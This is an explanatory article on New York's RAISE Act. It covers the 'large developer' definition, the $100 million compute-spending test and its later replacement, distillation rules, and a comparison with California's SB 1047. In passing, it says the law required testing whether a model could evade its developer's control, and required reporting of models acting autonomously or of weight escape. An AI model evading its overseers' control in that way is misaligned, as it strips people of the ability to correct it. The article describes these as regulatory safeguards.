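# New York's RAISE Act: the "large developer" definition and its $100 million compute-spending test

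## What did the RAISE Act require, and why did it matter who counted as a "large developer"?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), gives two examples of the dangers they had in mind: AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and AI that carries out crimes automatically.

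Most companies that make or use AI fall outside the act. The version the legislature passed put duties only on "large developers", in short those that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models (the spending test). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace this test. An amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced it with a test of annual revenue above $500 million (the revenue test). The amended duties begin on 1 January 2027.

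### Training, compute and their price

Developers produce a model by training it. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which help determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly.

Compute is the processing work that computer chips do, in this case to train a model. Larger models and longer training use more compute, so they cost more.

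Engineers measure compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The act's threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once, often for months.

Some developers own their chips, while others rent them by the hour from cloud companies, which publish their rates. Those rates make it possible to put a dollar figure on training even when the developer owns the chips, by calculating what renting them would have cost. The act as passed took this approach and valued compute at average published US cloud prices.

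The text that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted two kinds of model as frontier models: those above both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, and distilled versions of them that cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Distillation matters to a law based on spending because a distilled model can be nearly as powerful as the original at a fraction of the price.

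### What a large developer had to do

The version of the RAISE Act that passed was S6953-B, with the letter showing that legislators had amended the bill. Its duties centred on "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the act attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

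Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to describe:

- reasonable protections to reduce the risk of critical harm
- cybersecurity for the model, including against sophisticated attackers
- the tests for unreasonable risk, among them whether the model could evade its developer's control or help to create another frontier model
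- the senior staff responsible for compliance

The developer had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The published copy could leave out trade secrets, private data about employees or customers, and details that would endanger public safety. Both offices could ask to see a fuller version, redacted only where federal law required it.

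The developer also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Once a year it had to review the protocol against its models' current capabilities and industry best practice. It could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in any of these documents.

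A developer had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Critical harm counted as an incident. Four kinds of warning sign also counted if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of its controls, and unauthorized use. The report needed to include only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description.

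The act's strongest provision barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act also required appropriate safeguards against such a risk. "Deploy" covered the developer's own use of the model as well as release to others, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and compliance with the law. The act did not define "unreasonable". In practice, the developer would have made the first judgement, and the attorney general could have contested it in court.

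The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply. Private citizens could not sue under the act.

The penalties originally depended on compute spending. The first print of the bill, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), capped them at 5 percent of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent after that. The fixed caps that replaced them equal those percentages for a developer that had spent $200 million, so developers that had spent more faced a lower cap after the change. The first print also required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year. The B print has no such requirement, so a company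 could work out for itself whether it had crossed the $100 million line without giving the state the figure.

### Why everything turned on the definition

All of the duties above are in section 1421 of the act, which has five numbered subdivisions. The first lists what "the large developer" of a frontier model must do before deployment, and each of the other four opens with "A large developer shall". No other section of the B print requires an AI company to do anything. The penalties also applied only to large developers, because the attorney general could seek them only for a violation of section 1421, and only a large developer could violate it.

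Under the New York State Senate text, harm was "critical" only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or materially enabled it. A disaster that killed 100 people would not have met the definition if the model involved came from a company that was not a large developer.

Suppose two companies each train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and the models are equally capable. The first company's compute cost is $110 million. The second company starts training a year later, when cloud prices have dropped, and its compute cost is $90 million. If both release their models in New York, the first company must give the state a protocol, test records and incident reports, and risks a $10 million penalty if it doesn't. The act requires nothing of the second company, though other laws still apply to it. The act also requires nothing of a hospital that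 builds a patient helpline on either model, however large the hospital's budget, because the hospital has not trained a frontier model.

The one other important limit was that the act applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This would seldom have excluded a model on sale across the United States, so who had to comply depended almost entirely on the definition of a large developer.

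Two earlier prints of the bill, the first print and the A print, which the New York State Senate published in early June 2025, also covered newcomers. Anyone who set out to train a model that would make them a large developer had to write a basic safety protocol before training began and send a copy to the state. The B print dropped this rule, so a company could plan and finish its first frontier model with no duties under the bill until it came to deploy the model.

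The same revision removed annual independent third-party audits and protections for employees who disclosed serious risks. Some guides to the law describe these provisions as if they were still in it. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists a yearly independent audit among the requirements for large developers. The B print has only the developer's own annual review.

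### From bill to law

The main dates run as follows:

- 27 March 2025: Gounardes introduced the bill in the Senate. Bores had introduced the Assembly version on 5 March.
- 3 and 10 June 2025: the A and B prints appeared, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025).
- 12 June 2025: both houses passed the bill, as Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, record.
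- 19 December 2025: Hochul signed it.
- 6 January 2026: legislators introduced the amending bill, which passed the second chamber on 11 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives both dates.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the amendment.
- 10 November 2026: the state opened its registration portal for the companies that the amended act treats as large. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.
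- 1 January 2027: the amended law takes effect.

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes, who sponsored the original Senate bill, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a "RAISE Act 2.0" to expand the law. It would bring back a spending test, set at $1 billion over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026).

The six months between passage and signature are not unusual in New York. The legislature can force the governor to act sooner, but Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) explains that legislative leaders typically wait for the governor's office to request each bill. The office often requests controversial or legally complex bills late. The delay leaves time to bargain, which often produces a chapter amendment.

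A chapter amendment is a second bill that changes an act the governor has just signed. *What is a chapter amendment in New York*, from willstrustsestates.info, explains that the name comes from the way a signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of the Laws of New York. Only another bill can alter that chapter. The RAISE Act became Chapter 699 of 2025, according to the *2025 end of session report*.

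*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns on state government, illustrates the bargain with a hypothetical example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want to veto it, so the governor agrees to sign it if the legislature passes another bill the following session setting the limit at $12,000. As far as the group knows, such a deal is informal and not legally binding. The $2,000 limit applies from the day the governor signs the first bill until the governor signs the second.

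The RAISE Act followed this pattern, which explains why accounts of it can seem to contradict one another. The changes that some writers call the "December 2025 amendments" were only agreed that month, and the state enacted them in March 2026. The sponsors' announcement of 19 December describes the agreed version, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, although the text that Hochul signed that day still set the maximum at $30 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published two weeks later, is more precise, noting that the statute "as literally enacted" still identified covered developers by compute cost and that the revenue test was yet to come.

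The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moved the start to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until eight days after the original date. Read literally, then, the original act was in force for those eight days, with its $100 million test and $10 million penalties.

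## How did the $100 million test decide who was covered?

The spending test used three definitions in section 1420 of the act as passed: "compute cost", "frontier model" and "large developer". A company had to apply them in that order, because a model's compute cost helped determine whether it was a frontier model, and spending on frontier models determined who was a large developer.

### Compute cost

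In the B print, the New York State Senate text that became law, compute cost covered only a model's final training run. Salaries and data did not count. The developer had to use average cloud prices at the start of training, so a negotiated discount made no difference. The developer calculated the cost itself, and its assessment only had to be reasonable.

Compute cost covered only the final training run, so it left out spending on the smaller models that developers usually test designs on first and on the large runs they sometimes abandon partway through.

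The act did not define "final training run", though, and training usually has several stages. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text and other data, which is the main run. The developer later uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Suppose the main run costs $85 million and reinforcement learning costs $40 million. If the final run means all the stages that produced the finished model, the compute cost is $125 million and the model can qualify. If it means only the main run, the cost is $85 million. On the most literal reading, the final run is the last one, and the cost is $40 million.

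Counting both initial training and reinforcement learning seems the most sensible reading, since both produce the finished model. But a developer near the $100 million threshold could have argued for leaving reinforcement learning out. The amended act expressly counts it when measuring operations.

### Frontier models and the $100 million total

A full-size frontier model had to exceed both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute spending. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *The RAISE Act* (2025) that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, used the same two thresholds in its final version.

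A distilled model that cost more than $5 million could count as a frontier model no matter how few operations it had used, but only if it was distilled from a full-size frontier model. A model distilled from another distilled model did not count unless it was large and expensive enough to qualify as a full-size one.

To be a large developer, a company also needed a total compute cost above $100 million across its frontier models. Any company that had trained a full-size model already met this requirement, because that one model had cost more than $100 million. The total could make a difference only to a developer that had trained nothing but distilled models.

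Only compute spending on frontier models counted toward the $100 million. A company that spent a billion dollars on models that each fell short of the definition would still have a total of zero. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, confirmed in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that the $100 million was cumulative over all time. A company that had passed that amount would therefore continue to meet the test even if it never trained another frontier model.

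### What 10^26 operations cost

Whether the dollar threshold excluded anyone depends on what 10^26 operations cost. A simple formula gives an estimate:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour.

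Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed and 40 percent utilization, a chip completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. With those numbers, the dollar threshold excludes nobody, because any model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million.

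The dollar threshold starts to matter when a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations. A faster chip does not guarantee this, because it also costs more to rent. The type of arithmetic also affects how many operations a dollar buys. Developers have often trained models in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Using 8 digits roughly doubles a chip's maximum speed but is less precise. The act counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same way.

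The table compares Nvidia's H100 with its newer B200, assuming 40 percent utilization for both. The last column gives the hourly price below which a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million and so fallen outside the act.

| Chip and arithmetic | Operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Escapes below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 69 million | $1.44 |
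| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 35 million | $2.88 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 15 million | $6.48 |

The revenue test had replaced the spending test by late 2026, but prices from that period show what the compute would have cost. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two October figures for the H100: $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and a median advertised rate of $3.53. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, gives early December figures for the B200 from two price indices, $8.92 from Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. At these four prices, 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would have cost between about $190 million and $275 million, far above the $100 million threshold.

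In 8-bit arithmetic the result is much closer to $100 million. On the H100, it is $95 million at the price of completed rentals and $123 million at the advertised rate. The two measures draw on different data, as EconoTimes warns, but a developer would have had to choose one of them or something similar. The act's phrase, "average published market prices", suggests advertised rates, although an index of completed rentals is also published. The act also did not specify whether to average across all chips or only the type the developer had used, or how to price a chip that no cloud company rents out.

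The starting date could matter just as much. Ornn's price for the B200 was $6.38 three months before it reached $8.92. An 8-bit run that began at the earlier price would have had a compute cost of about $98 million, below the $100 million threshold. The same run begun three months later would have cost $138 million. Published prices also vary widely at the same point in time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 in late November, well above either index in the Ukrainian article.

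Few models would have fallen into this gap at 2026 prices. The lowest B200 price in that article is $5.52, from SemiAnalysis three months earlier, and even at that price an 8-bit run reaches $100 million at about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A real run would normally reach $100 million with fewer operations, because training keeps some of the calculation in higher precision. But the gap would have grown as computing became cheaper. At half that price, a model could have used more than twice the threshold number of operations and still cost less than $100 million.

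### Why distilled models counted

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models drew wide attention in early 2025. MultiState notes that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output. Bores did not want the law to bind only the companies that reached the frontier first while others, especially overseas, introduced similar risks at a fraction of the cost.

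The clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that prompted it. Bores said that DeepSeek's V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1, which was not a frontier model because it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He was thinking of a later company that might do the same with a larger model.

For a company that was already a large developer, the distillation clause determined which of its smaller models carried duties. Developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own flagship models, and MultiState gives o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples. Such a model would have been covered only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

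The clause did not require the developer to own the original model, so it could apply to a company that collected answers from a rival's chatbot and trained on them. That company might have struggled to tell whether the clause applied to it. It would have needed to know whether the rival's model had passed both thresholds, and the act did not make the rival publish either figure. It is also unclear whether the clause would have applied to a company that trained on web pages that happened to contain a frontier model's answers.

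Other limits would probably have caused disputes. The smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but there was no test of similarity. The technique also had to be supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. If a company used a large model to grade a small model's attempts and trained the small model on those grades, it could have argued that this was reinforcement learning and did not count.

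### Test cases

Some invented companies show how the definitions fit together. Assume that all of them release their models in New York.

- A company trains one model with more than 10^26 operations for $150 million. It is a large developer, because the model passes both thresholds and its cost alone satisfies the total.
- A company trains three models for $90 million each, all above 10^26 operations. It is not a large developer. None of the three is a full-size frontier model, so its $270 million counts for nothing. If it had made the same three models by distilling a frontier model, all of that money would have counted and the act would have applied.
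- A company spends $400 million on experiments and then $80 million on the final run. It is not a large developer, even though it has spent more than three times as much on compute as the company with the $150 million model.
- A company makes sixteen distilled frontier models at $6 million each. Its total is $96 million, so it is not a large developer. A seventeenth takes the total to $102 million and brings the company under the act.

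In the interview, Bores illustrated the distillation route with a company that makes twenty models at $5 million each. Under the wording that passed, that company would narrowly have missed being covered, because each model had to cost more than $5 million and the total had to exceed $100 million.

Most real companies were far from these borderline cases. When the bill passed, MultiState expected it to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few if any others (*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, 2025). Bores had put the number in the single digits, or perhaps the low double digits.

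### Buyers, universities and public bodies

A company could become a large developer without training a model. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties. Licensing the model, or releasing its weights publicly while retaining the copyright, would not have had this effect, because the original developer would have kept some rights.

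The transfer rule did not require the seller to have been a large developer. Read literally, it would have made someone who bought a single $6 million distilled model from a small company a large developer, even though the small company had not been one. The rule also did not explicitly end the seller's own status as a large developer. A seller with other frontier models would presumably have kept its duties for those.

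An accredited college or university was not a large developer "to the extent" that it was engaging in academic research. A university that spent $150 million training a model purely for research would have had no duties under the act. If it also sold access to the model, the exemption would probably not have covered the sales. The exemption did not extend to independent research institutes doing academic work or to companies that published papers. Bores said the bill was aimed at the temptation to skip safety steps under commercial pressure, which he did not see in academic research.

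The definition did not cover governments. Only a "person" could be a large developer, and the act's list of persons ran from individuals and companies to "any other nongovernmental organization". A federal laboratory could therefore have trained a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The same may have been true of a public university, in which case the academic exemption mattered mainly to private universities.

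### What changed between the prints

The test was broader when Bores and Gounardes introduced the bill. The table compares the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, with its two revisions from June.

| | First print (March) | A print (early June) | B print (as passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that counted | All compute used in training the model | Same | Final training run only |
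| Prices | Average market prices | Average published market prices | Same as A print |
| $5 million minimum | For at least one of the developer's frontier models | Same | For every distilled frontier model |
| Would-be large developers | Safety protocol before training | Same | No duties |
| Compute cost reported to the attorney general | Every year | No | No |
| Maximum penalties | 5%, then 15%, of total compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | Same as A print |
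| Corporate structures designed to avoid liability | Courts to disregard them | Same | No rule |

Most of the narrowing came in the B print, only days before both houses passed the bill. The switch to the final run was probably the most important change. Under the earlier wording, a developer could hardly have denied that reinforcement learning was part of "training a model", and would have had a weaker case for leaving out a failed first attempt.

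Moving the $5 million minimum helped companies that made cheap distilled models. In the New York State Senate's first print and A print, a distilled model was a frontier model whatever it cost. Once a developer had one frontier model that cost more than $5 million, even its cheapest distillations counted towards the $100 million and were subject to the bill's duties. In the B print, a $1 million distillation was not a frontier model, so it didn't count towards the total and could be released without a protocol.

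The A print dropped both the reporting of compute cost and the percentage penalties based on it. The attorney general no longer needed the figure to calculate fines, but the state lost its only regular source of information about which developers were above the $100 million threshold.

As passed, the act left the state little to check, because a company that decided it was below $100 million did not have to write down its calculation or keep the records behind it. The ban on false statements would have helped little, since it applied only to large developers and only to documents the act required, which did not include a compute-cost calculation. The attorney general could still have sued a company that appeared to be above the threshold and sought its training records through the court, but would have had to start from outside evidence, such as public estimates of a model's size or information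 from an employee.

The B print dropped the rule on corporate structures, which would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had organized themselves to avoid penalties and the arrangement would have stopped the state from recovering money. That rule did not directly address a company that split its spending to stay below the threshold. To cover such a company, the attorney general would have had to rely on the definition of a "person", which included a "group of persons acting in concert". If one subsidiary made nine of the seventeen $6 million distilled models and a sister company made the other eight, neither would have reached $100 million alone. The state would have had to persuade a court that the two were acting in concert and that their spending should be counted together.

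## Why measure spending on compute, and how well does it track risk?

Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsors, wanted to cover the few companies able to build the most capable models without burdening startups or universities. Only a rich company can pay for a very large training run, so they used spending on training to identify those companies.

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores blames competition for the danger. If one company does six months of safety testing while a rival does three and launches first, the slower company loses customers and does less testing next time. A legal minimum that binds both companies removes the advantage of testing less. Bores compares this with the cybersecurity rules that New York adopted for financial institutions in 2017, which did not drive Wall Street away.

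The argument works only if the spending test covers every serious competitor. If the rival can build an equally capable model for $90 million, the first company faces the same pressure as before and also has compliance costs.

The $100 million condition mattered mostly for the future, because as computing became cheaper, the operations threshold alone would have covered more and more companies. The condition excluded any startup or laboratory that could one day perform 10^26 operations for, say, $20 million. It also made it likely that companies under the act could afford compliance staff.

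### The dispute over startups

In June 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that the bill would harm New York's 9,000 AI startups. Hardly any of them could have been large developers. A startup that builds a product on another company's model has not trained a frontier model, and one that trains its own for $2 million has spent 2% of the threshold. The bill could have harmed such startups only indirectly, which is a much weaker claim than the group made. A large developer might have raised its prices to cover compliance, or kept a model out of New York because of the ban on unreasonable risk, and startups that relied on the model would have suffered.

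Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower objection the same month, warning that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which put smaller companies at risk. Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on compute for the final training runs of frontier models, and that courts typically reserve the largest fines for severe violations.

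Clark was partly right about minor violations. The caps of $10 million and $30 million applied to every breach of section 1421, from releasing a dangerous model to sending an incident report late. But the law firm Willkie (2025) notes that the penalty had to reflect the severity of the violation, so the attorney general would have struggled to justify a very large fine for a late report.

The claim about smaller companies is true only if "smaller" means smaller than Google. A company had to have spent over $100 million on compute to count as a large developer, though it might still have had few employees and little revenue. For a company at that threshold, the switch from percentage caps to fixed ones had raised the maximum first fine from $5 million to $10 million. Clark's warning therefore applies to a young AI laboratory that has just trained its first frontier model, but not to an ordinary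 startup.

Bores's reply matches the act closely, except that a company could become a large developer without spending anything on training if it bought full rights to a frontier model. Clark also complained that some key definitions were unclear. This objection was stronger, since the act never explained what a "final training run" was.

### California's SB 1047

Both thresholds came from California, where State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Wiener defended the bill much as Bores later defended his. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), he argued that the spending thresholds would exempt most smaller startups.

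The table shows what New York kept and what it changed.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size model | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same |
| Prices | Average cloud prices at the start of training | Average published US cloud prices at the start of training |
| Who assessed the cost | The developer, reasonably | Same |
| Compute that counted | All compute used to train the model | Final training run only |
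| Models made from other models | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Distilled, costing over $5 million |
| Universities | No exception in the definition of a developer | Exempt for academic research |
| First duties | Before training | Before deployment |
| Operations threshold | State agency to update it every year | Fixed |
| Dollar thresholds | Adjusted for inflation | Fixed |

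Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. SB 1047 treated a company that fine-tuned a model on a large enough scale as the developer of a new covered model. New York had no such rule. A company that spent $60 million fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not have become a large developer, because its own spending was below $100 million.

California's Government Operations Agency had to set new operations thresholds by 1 January 2027 and review them annually. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and others. A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve the thresholds.

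This power did not extend to the dollar thresholds, and a full-size model had to exceed both the compute and the dollar threshold to be covered. At the late-2026 chip prices used earlier for the cost of 10^26 operations, $100 million buys between about 3.6 × 10^25 and 5.3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the act would still not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^25, because its compute would have cost less than $100 million.

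Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, and took no account of whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

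New York's distillation clause partly addresses the first objection, since it covers some small models that inherit their abilities from large ones. A small model trained from scratch to design viruses would still have been outside the act. The second objection is harder to meet without giving up the sponsors' aim. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything its customers will do with it, so a law based on use would have to regulate the customers too, including many startups that Bores and Gounardes wanted to leave alone.

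For a model trained from scratch, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act used the same thresholds. New York's narrower reach came from the changes in the table. Some contemporary accounts exaggerated the difference between the bills. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) contrasts SB 1047, which critics called too broad, with the RAISE Act, which it describes as aimed only at frontier models.

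### Four kinds of threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents their findings. It was published on 17 June 2025, five days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and compares four properties that a law could use to decide whom it covers. The table lists the report's examples of each property and shows when a company would learn whether the law covers it.

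| Property | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Employers with at most 10 workers can skip some injury records | At any time |
| Cost | Compute used in training | Industrial plants need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Lead limit for children's products | After training |
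| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the threshold should match the purpose of the law. The RAISE Act was meant to prevent critical harm, so the most direct approach would have been to test each model for dangerous abilities. Bommasani and colleagues call this promising but say it is still unclear which tests are reliable. They also warn against generic measures of a developer's size, which could miss small but influential laboratories and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

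Cost is a practical measure partly because a developer can estimate it when budgeting, long before anyone can test the finished model, and so has time to prepare. This lead time mattered less after New York dropped the duties that applied before training, but writing a protocol still takes time. A company is also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, because a $100 million run requires thousands of chips and a decision by senior managers. One commentary, *RTFB*, calls the act's use of published cloud prices "as clear and generous as one could hope", although developers could have disputed which prices and which stages of training counted.

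The main objection is that cost measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Bommasani and colleagues add that different types of model, such as text and image models, need very different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, which developers have increasingly relied on to improve results. Because the act counted only certain spending, a company could try to stay below the threshold by moving work into stages or affiliates whose spending didn't count.

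Another problem is that the RAISE Act as passed let developers make the first decision about whether it applied to them. The academics note that an earlier AI policy in New York had shown the danger of letting companies decide this for themselves, because many did nothing.

They advise against using cost thresholds alone. If lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, with closer scrutiny of the developers it picks out. They also prefer counting operations to counting dollars, because monetary cost is hard to compare between developers. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this model. It presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but regulators can also consider test results, the number of business users and other evidence, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold. New York had no second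 step, so a model below the thresholds was outside the act however dangerous it proved to be, unless the distillation clause applied.

### How well compute predicts capability

More compute generally produces a more capable model, all else being equal, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then used families of Meta's Llama models, within which the training method had stayed the same, to measure how much capability rose with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms, in which they included better training data.

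Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ 6^*t*

A year after a model is trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the act's threshold, a developer could match it with about 8 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall outside the act because it would be below the operations threshold, even though it would still cost more than $150 million at the 16-bit prices used earlier. After two years, the same capability would take about 1.4 × 10^25 operations and cost less than $40 million.

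The sixfold figure is very uncertain, as results for the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year. The study also measures general ability on tests, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, and the ability to help with a biological weapon might change at a different rate. Still, even if the true rate were far below the central estimate, a fixed threshold would go out of date within a few years.

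Anthropic's models provide more direct evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives data on how the company's models had improved over time. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the count includes reinforcement learning, so these models were below the threshold even on the broadest reading of "final training run".

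One sufficiently large and expensive model would still have made Anthropic a large developer under the act as passed. But the act's pre-deployment duties applied only to frontier models, so most of the company's 2026 releases would have needed no protocol or test records. The exceptions would have been any models Anthropic had distilled from a full-size frontier model for more than $5 million.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson about a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. Such errors would have been a problem for New York's attorney general, who might have had to rely on outside estimates to show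 that a company was covered.

When legislators were considering the bill, a frontier model could already fall below both thresholds. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes. Bommasani and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025.

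Another example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which was the most capable model available when it came out in August 2025, although it had used less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, where extra compute was producing quick gains. Compute can also overstate capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

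Transformer also describes how companies spend large amounts of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before a long training run. The act did not count those experiments. A developer could therefore spend heavily on making its final run more efficient, and the more efficient the run, the less likely the act was to cover the resulting model.

### How many models cross a fixed threshold?

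*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports estimates that only two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 operations by April 2025. If that is right, at most two companies had released a full-size frontier model by then, whereas MultiState expected the act to cover five companies or slightly more. But the act would not take effect until 2026, and other companies could have crossed the 10^26 threshold by then.

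Kumar and Manning forecast rapid growth in the number of models above compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent chance of between 45 and 148. For a threshold of 10^25, the median was 165.

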